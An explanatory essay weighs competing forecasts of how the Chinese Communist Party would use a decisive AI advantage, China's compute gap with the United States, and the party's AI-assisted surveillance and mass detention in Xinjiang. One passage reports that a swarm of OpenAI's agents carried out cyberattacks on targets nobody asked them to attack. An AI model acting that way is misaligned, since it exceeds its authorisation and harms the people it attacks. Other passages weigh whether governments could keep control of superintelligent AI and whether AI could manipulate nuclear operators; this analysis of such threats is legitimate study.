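# How the Chinese Communist Party would use a decisive AI advantage: the competing predictions and their evidence

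## What is a decisive AI advantage, and who in China would control it?

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP, or "the party") has governed China since 1949 and directs its government, courts, armed forces and security services. In the 2020s people began to disagree, mostly in the United States, about what the party would do if it had far more powerful artificial intelligence than anyone else. Some forecasters expect permanent repression inside China and domination outside it. Others expect the party to secure its own rule, press a few old territorial claims and otherwise leave other countries alone. People cite these forecasts in arguments about selling chips to China, how fast American companies should build AI, and how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead.

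Both forecasts concern a power that no state has today. Much of the confusion comes from using "leading in AI" to describe advantages of very different sizes.

### Three sizes of advantage

An AI lead means having better AI than a rival on some measure, by any margin. The smallest lead that matters here is a few months in model quality, as when one country's best systems write code or find software flaws at a level the other country's systems will reach half a year later. The leading country gains sales, prestige and perhaps better hacking tools for a few months, but that isn't enough to make another government surrender.

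A military and industrial edge is much larger. A country with this edge uses AI to produce weapons, logistics and factory output that its rivals cannot match, and it would probably win a conventional war against any of them. It still cannot do as it likes with a rival that has nuclear weapons, because that rival could destroy its cities even after losing the conventional war.

A decisive AI advantage is an AI lead large and lasting enough that no other state or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way by force. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom defines it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", a definition quoted in the essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The essay observes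 that people who want to race China seldom use the term, though their argument depends on something like it. Both definitions describe what the holder could do, but not what it would want. It might conquer its neighbours, or it might only make itself safe from attack.

### From a lead of months to force

The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives one of the fullest accounts of how a small lead in AI could become decisive. In this account, once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory can run vast numbers of them day and night to build better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. This loop eventually produces superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. If the loop runs quickly, Aschenbrenner argues, the leader could have substantially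 superhuman systems while a rival only months behind has roughly human-level ones.

How much the loop extends a lead depends on compute, the stock of specialised chips on which AI trains and runs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this lets it do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The gain is smaller than the compute ratio because research is hard to divide among many workers. A lab that kept up that speed for a year would still end it about eleven months further ahead, measured at the slower lab's pace.

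In Aschenbrenner's account, automated scientists would next compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, including hacking that cripples an enemy's forces, drone swarms, and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Robots would then take over factory labour, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The leader could then build interceptors by the million and drones by the billion, and could use or threaten force against anyone.

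Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much.

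The example shows that technology a few decades ahead, with nothing miraculous in it, can make numbers almost irrelevant. The war's end also matters for predicting what the party would do, because the coalition's political aims, not its military power, determined where it stopped. It could have gone on to Baghdad but chose not to, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and the argument is most contested for countries that do. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent military could disarm a nuclear power before it fired. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the launchers, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International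 Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a disarming strike must succeed in a great many places at once, on the first attempt, without any rehearsal against the real target. The defender could also cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose its line of attack by a coin flip that no machine can predict, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. Fearon concludes that a state able to destroy even some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are.

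He concedes that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and his replies assume that the weaker state sees the danger early enough to adapt. But the attacker has the harder task, because even a government that is 95 percent sure of destroying every enemy warhead would be risking its own cities. So the step from a military and industrial edge to a decisive AI advantage is the most speculative in the chain.

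Taiwan, Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam have no nuclear weapons, so a Chinese military and industrial edge might be decisive against them by itself, unless the United States would risk a nuclear exchange on their behalf.

Another dispute is over how quickly AI could change military power. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that a government controlling a new model could deploy its military abilities "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, answered in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding adds that Anthropic took its "weeks" from a discussion of weapons development in the Ukraine war, where, in his view, enthusiasts have oversold AI drones. He allows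 in one sentence that AI could differ from electricity if it speeds up its own development. Laboratories already use their models to help build the next ones, so that exception deserves more room than he gives it, though it applies more strongly to software than to shipbuilding.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that anyone who predicts domination should answer several questions. The paper responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since different countries could lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and energy. The other questions are whether the advantage is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether its holder can deploy it at scale,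 and whether it will outlast the next model release. To turn a higher-scoring model into a drone force, a country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units.

Bauschard's questions are a fair test of whether an AI advantage is decisive. The advantage would have to work outside the laboratory, overcome countermeasures, be available in quantity and last despite the rival's attempts to catch up. A six-month lead on a leaderboard doesn't establish any of these. Aschenbrenner would reply that a six-month lead at the right moment could produce all four, but that depends on how quickly AI systems can help build better ones.

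### Who would decide

In China the party stands above the state. Ministers, judges, generals and provincial governors owe their posts to it, and party committees inside each ministry and province outrank the officials who run them. The party has about 100 million members, but power is concentrated in a Central Committee of about 200 full members, a Politburo of roughly two dozen, and, at the top, a Politburo Standing Committee of seven men. Xi Jinping has led the party as general secretary since 2012. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, his main state office, and in 2022 he took a third term as party leader with a Standing Committee of allies. Formally, the Standing Committee would decide how to use a decisive AI advantage, but its other six members seem very unlikely to overrule Xi.

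Xi is 73 and has named no successor, so someone else might decide how to use a decisive AI advantage. That makes forecasts based on Xi's character weaker than forecasts based on the party's institutional goals.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, belongs to the party, not the state. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission, where Xi has the final word as chairman. Rank gives officers little protection from him. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general.

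Companies hold most of China's AI. Many are private, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). The party's power over them is partly legal. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 make companies register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Another regulation requires makers of network products to report software flaws to the government. Anthropic claims that the party would have had first access if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. Ding writes in ChinAI that this claim has "some validity", then cites a study that found the reporting rule unclear about who counts as a provider and how serious a flaw must be. The study also cast doubt on whether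 the ministry in charge could handle the volume of reports.

The state's informal hold over companies probably matters more. In 2020, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities stopped the share sale of his finance company Ant and began a long campaign against technology firms. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the heads of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can never forget that the state could do the same to them. Beijing also restricts their purchases of Nvidia's chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones, although they are desperate for computing power. If the government can make companies accept these restrictions, it can presumably make them hand over a model.

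The party's power over founders does not guarantee it control over what they build. If the research loop ran as fast as Aschenbrenner imagines, a few engineers would understand the new system well before the Standing Committee did. Bauschard, writing about the United States, asks why anyone should assume that a government would still control an AI strong enough to overcome every other source of power. The same question applies to the party, but most forecasts of its behaviour take its control for granted.

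### Where China stands in late 2026

China trails the United States by less than a year in model quality. Wang's Freedom Frequency essay puts the American lead at six to nine months. In July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chris McGuire put it at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He cited a joint American and British government assessment that placed K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more".

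MeriTalk reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found the best American model ahead by just 2.7 percent in March, and Rogelberg (2026) drew the conclusion in the headline *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. This finding is compatible with accounts of a larger lead, because a few points on a test can take half a year to make up, and a test score is a poor guide to which model can break into a defended network. China has also kept close partly by using American technology. McGuire reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had extracted from American models, a practice known as distillation.

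The gap in compute is far wider, but many of the figures come from parties with a stake in the issue. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. It cites one analysis that projects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that projects the United States will end up with about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens the controls.

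Epoch AI, a research group that sells neither chips nor models, worked mainly from customs records and found that the United States took 72 percent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share was about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips, because its chips are weaker. The American advantage is therefore seven or eight to one, compared with Wang's figure of roughly seven and Parrack's of nine.

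Anthropic is therefore right about the direction of the gap and roughly right about its size, though its figures are at the high end. Its 11 to 1 ratio depends on Washington adopting the policy that Anthropic recommends. Its 4 percent figure for Huawei compares the output of two companies, but Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, rented abroad or smuggled in, so China as a whole is better supplied than that figure suggests. China's own chip industry still matters more each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. But the scale remains small, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest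 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China leads the United States in manufacturing and electricity generation. It produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value and installs more industrial robots than any other country. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. If Aschenbrenner is right that the winner must turn designs into billions of drones, China is better prepared for that manufacturing than for the research that comes before it. Wang used to think that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its shortage of compute. He now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to American ones.

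China could catch up faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such a theft is possible, and he judges that the leading labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. China would still have one-ninth as much hardware as the United States to run the stolen model on. To gain a decisive AI advantage in the next few years, the party would probably need a well-timed theft and either a collapse of the export controls or a breakthrough in Chinese chips. This looks unlikely on current numbers, though the labs' weak security makes the theft plausible.

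## What do the competing forecasts predict?

People who warn about Chinese AI and people who dismiss the warnings often have different events in mind. Between them they describe five uses that the party could make of an AI advantage:

1. Entrenchment at home. The party makes its rule so secure that neither revolt, a split in the elite nor a struggle over succession could end it.
2. Forced settlement of existing territorial claims. The party takes Taiwan, and imposes its position in the South China Sea and on the Indian border, by force or by a threat that nobody dares to test.
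3. Deference and censorship abroad. Other countries keep their own governments, but officials, companies and citizens there avoid offending the party and side with it in disputes.
4. Domination. The party defeats other countries militarily, then rules them or chooses who does.
5. Restraint or sharing. The party leaves other countries alone, or gives them the technology on generous terms.

The party could combine several of these, such as entrenching itself, taking Taiwan and then stopping. Each also requires a different amount of power. Entrenchment doesn't require a lead over the United States, because the party only has to overpower its own citizens. Taking Taiwan requires the military strength to defeat American forces or keep them away. Deference can result from trade and cheap technology. Only dominating nuclear-armed countries requires a decisive AI advantage. If China stays behind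 in AI, domination becomes much less likely, but the odds of entrenchment hardly change.

### Warnings of repression and conquest

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predates today's models but is still the starkest warning. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could police the country with millions of robots, have AI systems assess every citizen for dissent, and catch the disloyal with near-perfect lie detection. Because the robots would always obey, coups and uprisings would no longer threaten the ruler, and a dictatorship could become permanent for the first time in history. He also fears that the dictator would conquer other countries, and thinks a lead of months might be enough, for instance if drones could threaten every opposing leader and their families.

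Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to expect this of the party. One is that anyone with so much power, an American president as much as Xi, would find it hard not to use it. The other is the party's record: its reverence for Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, Xi's indefinite rule, the threats against Taiwan and the wish for a world order centred on China. Most of this record concerns people the party already governs, so it is strong evidence that the party would entrench its rule, decent evidence that it would attack Taiwan and weak evidence that it would conquer anywhere else. Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that it might leave other countries alone. He wants America to win because he thinks relying on that would be too dangerous.

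In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine powerful AI as 50 million people in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working at many times human speed. A government that controlled such AI would have four tools for seizing power: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The essay is only partly about China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly.

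Amodei ranks the party first among those who might misuse AI, because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, followed by other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He is most confident about what would happen inside China, where he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome". He expects most of its victims to live there. This wouldn't depend on China defeating its rivals. If several powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, as the superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

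Amodei is more tentative about conquest. He suggests that AI could manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A government might also get around nuclear deterrence, he says, by using only surveillance and propaganda to gain control of another country, so gradually that the target's leaders never saw a moment when retaliation made sense. Fearon concedes a similar gap in his own defence of deterrence. But it is hard to see how propaganda alone would give Beijing control of another country's army, courts and police. Amodei grants that none of this may be feasible, and concludes that the stakes are too high to take the chance. That is a good argument for caution, but not evidence of whether the party would attempt conquest.

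In the unfavourable scenario in *2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, Chinese models are still a few months behind and slightly less capable than American ones. The harm comes from how quickly China's government, army and companies adopt them. Chinese military hackers get into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, giving Beijing influence over those markets. The introduction mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the scenario. *2028* therefore predicts entrenchment, deference abroad and a shift in the military balance with AI capabilities near parity. It doesn't forecast what the party would do with a decisive AI advantage.

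In the favourable scenario, the United States has an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression and gives it leverage over Beijing. But Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to a breakthrough, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort while they still could. If that is right, losing in AI could lead the party to try to settle a territorial claim by force, even without an advantage of its own.

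By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole AI industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. But he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because Chinese projects that overtook them could dominate democracies militarily.

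In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives no argument that China would choose to dominate other countries. Bauschard also complains that the passage takes a government's control of AI for granted. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's first worry there is that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. He discusses domination only for the case in which they keep control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises a new hotline that lets the two governments report AI incidents to each other. Such cooperation makes sense only if the party would keep some agreements, at least while it lacks the upper hand. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties on the same assumption.

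Other warnings are narrower or rest on less evidence. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, expects that if China built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, party governance would shape how the systems behave, how they are used and on what terms China exports them. This forecast concerns influence and censorship abroad and does not depend on a war. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that Beijing wants AI dominance as the foundation of an international order "built on control". He recalls seeing a book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi during a New Year's speech in 2018 and taking it as a sign of the stakes. The book suggests that Xi took AI seriously, but it doesn't show what he wanted it for.

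### Doubts about the danger

Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, collects warnings from Amodei, Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Ted Cruz and others. He finds that they slide between three threat models:

- Conquest by China, which overthrows the American government, perhaps while taking over the world.
- Loss of prestige to China, which becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its system as many have copied America's.
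- A China that can no longer be overthrown, because AI protects its government from the United States.

Panickssery thinks that readers take most of the warnings to mean conquest, and that this fear is unfounded. He cites China's record of wars and foreign bases, and Henry Kissinger's view that Chinese leaders feel no mission to spread their system. He argues that Amodei's words actually describe a regime that nobody could remove. In his view, anyone who objects to that on America's behalf is objecting to the United States losing the option of overthrowing the Chinese government.

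This correction is useful, but it leaves out the Chinese public, who have the most to lose. AI that protected the party from Washington would also protect it from 1.4 billion Chinese people, who might want a different government for their own reasons. The essay also never mentions Taiwan, so the three threat models omit the one place where Beijing openly reserves the right to use force. The essay's defenders see Taiwan as an unfinished civil war that reveals little about Beijing's plans for anyone else. Others answer that the island makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its capture would hurt the West whatever the motive.

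Panickssery himself raises the best objection to his case, which is that perhaps countries become aggressive when they become strong, and China has seemed peaceful because it was weak. In 1895, a European could have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent. Within a few years, it had taken the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. A reader's reply under the essay goes further, arguing that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no downside, "obviously they would do so."

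The reader's claim is the most confident in the debate, and it depends on the assumption of "almost no cost". If that assumption held, the party's record would be a poor guide, because the party has never faced such a choice. But ruling foreign populations has costs that military superiority doesn't remove, and a government can be safe from its neighbours without governing them. The reader has shown that one restraint on the party would disappear, but not that the party wants to do what that restraint now prevents.

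Some of Amodei's critics object to his starting from autocracy. They say the term describes how a government treats its own people, and that someone worried about foreign danger should ask whether the government is aggressive. They also say he neglects the security dilemma, in which each side arms to defend itself, looks threatening to the other and sets off an escalation neither wanted. They are right that repression at home doesn't prove a plan for conquest. But it may still affect how a government acts abroad, because a government that fears its own citizens' opinions has a reason to care what foreigners and exiles tell those citizens.

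Another group of sceptics accepts that the party would misuse advanced AI but doubts that an American advantage would be much better. They point out that Washington also uses AI for war and hacking, and that American wealth hasn't reached all Americans. They also argue that if superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, it hardly matters which country builds it first, and that the party's obsession with control might make it quicker to stop a dangerous system. One defender of this position admitted that the argument was a little vague about how the party would use AI it could control. This is a serious gap, because a decisive AI advantage is worth having only if the AI can be controlled.

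Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, instead questions China's ability, arguing that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examines how AGI could cause either Washington or Beijing to gain or lose power, so it doesn't assume that AGI would automatically bring dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

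Almost nobody outside the Chinese government predicts that the party would share a decisive advantage. The closest thing to such a prediction is Beijing's own proposals. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with promises of cooperation and technology sharing. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, reads the plan as an attempt to build a rival to the British and American institutes that test advanced models. Beijing could intend both, since a country can share technology to gain influence.

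### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Predicted use | Size of advantage | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Entrenchment and domination | One to three years' lead in superintelligence, perhaps months | The temptation of power; the party's record |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Entrenchment; possibly domination | None for entrenchment; a runaway lead for domination | China's existing surveillance state; AI that builds better AI |
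| Anthropic, May 2026 | Entrenchment, influence abroad, a stronger army | Near parity | Current repression and hacking; fast adoption; cheap exports |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Ability to dominate democracies | A lead of unstated size | AI-driven drones |
| Johnson, 2025 | Influence through exported AI | Success in building AGI | Party control of technology planning |
| Panickssery | Entrenchment; restraint towards distant countries | Victory in the "AI race", undefined | Record on war and bases; no urge to convert others |
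| Reader replying to Panickssery | Domination | Monopoly on superintelligence | Conquest would cost almost nothing |
| Critics who separate autocracy from aggression | Entrenchment; no presumption of domination | Unstated | Repression at home doesn't imply a threat abroad |
| Beijing's 2025 proposals | Sharing | Unstated | Official promises |

Nobody in the table denies that the party would use AI to entrench itself. Panickssery describes its control over business, speech and religion as highly invasive, and Amodei's critics concede that AI could tighten it. They disagree about what this means for people outside China. Amodei thinks that permanent repression of the Chinese people would be a catastrophe in its own right, while Panickssery asks why it should be a reason for Americans to race.

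The direct disagreement about domination has narrowed to whether the party would take over other countries if it could do so safely. Aschenbrenner thinks the chance that it would is too high to risk, and the reader who answered Panickssery thinks it obviously would. Panickssery says there is no evidence for this. Anthropic's *2028* can't settle the question, because China never has that option in its scenarios. Vagle can't settle it either, because someone can be right that China will lose without knowing what it would do if it won.

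Forecasters write least about the possibility that China would settle its territorial claims by force, although this is the only use of force abroad that Beijing announces in advance. Aschenbrenner mentions Taiwan as evidence of the party's character, and Amodei mentions it as a democracy that needs help against cyberattacks. Neither asks whether the party would stop after taking Taiwan. But a war over Taiwan would require a much smaller advantage than world conquest, so it is far more likely.

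The alarmed side also seems not to notice how much it supports one of Panickssery's suspicions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that democracies should give their intelligence services AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also floats the stronger position that autocracy may be an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. Leaders in Beijing who read this would have grounds to see entrenching their rule as self-defence. They would probably want to do so anyway, but this motive makes it harder to tell from their pursuit of AI whether they mean to attack anyone.

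### What the forecasters stand to gain

In *2028*, Anthropic also asks Washington to stop distillation by Chinese companies and to promote American AI abroad. Like chip controls, both would help its business. Amodei's newer proposals for embedded inspectors and limits on the pace of development would constrain Anthropic too, and the company has already accepted the inspectors. But his forecast about China limits how much slowing he has to support.

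Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI at about the time he published his essays, so he gains if investors come to share his view of AI. The defence industry has a more obvious interest. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, as saying that a country that falls behind in AI may find it "impossible ... to ever catch up".

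Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a contest with China. During that period, the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, received a $249 million Pentagon deal. The belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance helped motivate the Biden administration's export controls. Other firms use the threat from China to resist regulation. Responsible Statecraft names the Meta-funded American Edge Project among the groups that invoke China, and argues that lobbyists can use national security to make almost any AI rule look unpatriotic.

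The sceptics also have commitments that could bias them. Fear of China is the main objection to slowing AI down, so anyone who wants a slowdown has a reason to find that fear exaggerated. Vagle's article defends a slowdown against this objection. Chip companies that want to sell to China also benefit if people think the fear is exaggerated.

Forecasters' interests matter most when nobody can check their claims, though having an interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Outsiders can count chips and test models, so figures will sooner or later contradict a company that exaggerates China's progress. But no one can check what the party would do with a power it has never held, so a forecaster who overstates or understates that danger runs little risk of exposure.

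### Does anyone give a probability?

None of the forecasters in the table gives a probability for what the party would do. Amodei explicitly declines to, writing of his whole essay that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." Surveys of AI experts mostly cover when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and seldom cover what a particular government would do with it.

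Scenario exercises address the subject more directly but don't estimate probabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises therefore show how beliefs about the size of an advantage change American policy, but they provide no evidence about Chinese intentions. A separate RAND report explores eight long-run geopolitical outcomes and how much depends on whether AGI development is centralised, but the inclusion of an outcome doesn't imply that it is likely.

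Estimating the chance that China would try to dominate other countries requires multiplying at least three probabilities: that China gains a decisive AI advantage, that the party keeps control of the AI, and that it then chooses domination. If, for illustration, the first is 5 percent and the second is 80 percent, then putting the third at 50 percent gives a 2 percent chance of attempted domination, and putting it at 5 percent gives 0.2 percent. Aschenbrenner and Panickssery disagree mostly about the third probability, while Vagle's article bears on the first. Entrenchment doesn't depend on the first, so a person could consistently think Chinese world domination very unlikely and permanent repression inside China quite likely.

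## How does the party use AI to control people in China now?

One reason forecasters agree that the party would use AI to entrench itself is that it already uses AI on the people it governs. Most warnings cite Xinjiang and Hong Kong. In Xinjiang, a north-western region home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, the police ran a data platform that picked out people for mass detention. In Hong Kong, Beijing took about a year to end political freedoms it had promised to leave alone until 2047. AI mattered a good deal in Xinjiang but hardly at all in Hong Kong, so the cases support different conclusions.

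### How the Xinjiang platform picks people out

A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang police with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the fullest public account of how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to access the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what officers had to record and investigate, but not how the central computers processed the results.

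Machines collect some of the platform's data. Cameras, some with facial recognition, log people and vehicles, and other devices record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints scan identity cards, and drivers must swipe theirs to buy petrol. The platform also draws on electricity records. Officials collect the rest by hand. From 2014, the regional authorities sent 200,000 of them from government offices and state companies to visit homes regularly and enter details such as a person's height, blood type, religious practice and relatives abroad. A separate campaign took DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. The platform links its records to each person's national identity number.

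The platform then looks for anything the authorities consider abnormal. It raises an alert when someone other than the registered owner fills up a car, when a phone drops off the network, when a household uses too much electricity, or when somebody stays abroad "too long". The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding the front door as a warning sign. Officers may also have to investigate a person because a relative has a new phone number.

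Each alert becomes a task on an officer's phone, with the person's name, address, identity number and supposed problem. If the alert is for high electricity use, the officer visits the person and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no domestic purpose, or no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further and sends the answer back. At checkpoints, officers may be told to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest on the spot. The app also scores officials on how well they complete these tasks, so their superiors can monitor them too.

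Human Rights Watch interviewed former residents who had been subjected to this surveillance. A woman it calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Her mother was frightened and got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the police detained both mother and son. Another resident, Alim, set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. The police advised him to stay at home.

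Recognising faces and number plates relies on AI, and the central system may use more AI than outsiders can see. But Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules like "if this, then investigate", and that it was probably less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. It also depended on an enormous amount of human work. One official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the work it created.

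Crude software was enough to control people, because officials had to act on its results, right or wrong. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow the software without question.

### From an alert to a camp

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records how officials responded to the platform's alerts during one week in June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform gave local officials the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, placed 706 in criminal detention, and put 2,096 under surveillance.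 They could not yet detain another 5,508.

Within a week, officials had locked up about two-thirds of the people on the list, and they sent 22 people to the camps for every one they treated as a criminal suspect. The rule behind this is in a second leaked bulletin, *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019). If officials could not rule out suspicion, they were to put the person in "concentrated training" and keep checking.

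The first bulletin also shows how poor the data could be. Some people on the list had moved away, some had phones registered in other names, and some had died but other people were still using their documents. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, added a handwritten note that local party and police chiefs should check more intensively. The exact figures may be slightly off, because the four prefectures' totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the stated sum.

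No official count of detainees exists. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps at that time, and ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the leaked bulletins, puts the number detained at more than a million. These estimates come from outside China and rely on leaked files, satellite images and testimony. They could be off by a wide margin without much changing the overall conclusion.

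The most authoritative assessment came from the UN's human rights office on 31 August 2022 (OHCHR 2022). The office had been asking for access to Xinjiang since 2018. In March 2021 it sent Beijing a formal request for data and got no formal response. The assessment relied heavily on the Chinese government's own laws, statistics and court decisions. The office also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in Xinjiang's facilities. It judged some of the leaked files very likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and based no finding on a leaked file alone.

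Two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. The UN human rights office called the allegations of patterns of torture "credible", the UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province* reports, and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It did not use the word genocide, which the American government had used in January 2021. It also found that detention had since shifted from the camps towards formal imprisonment, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*.

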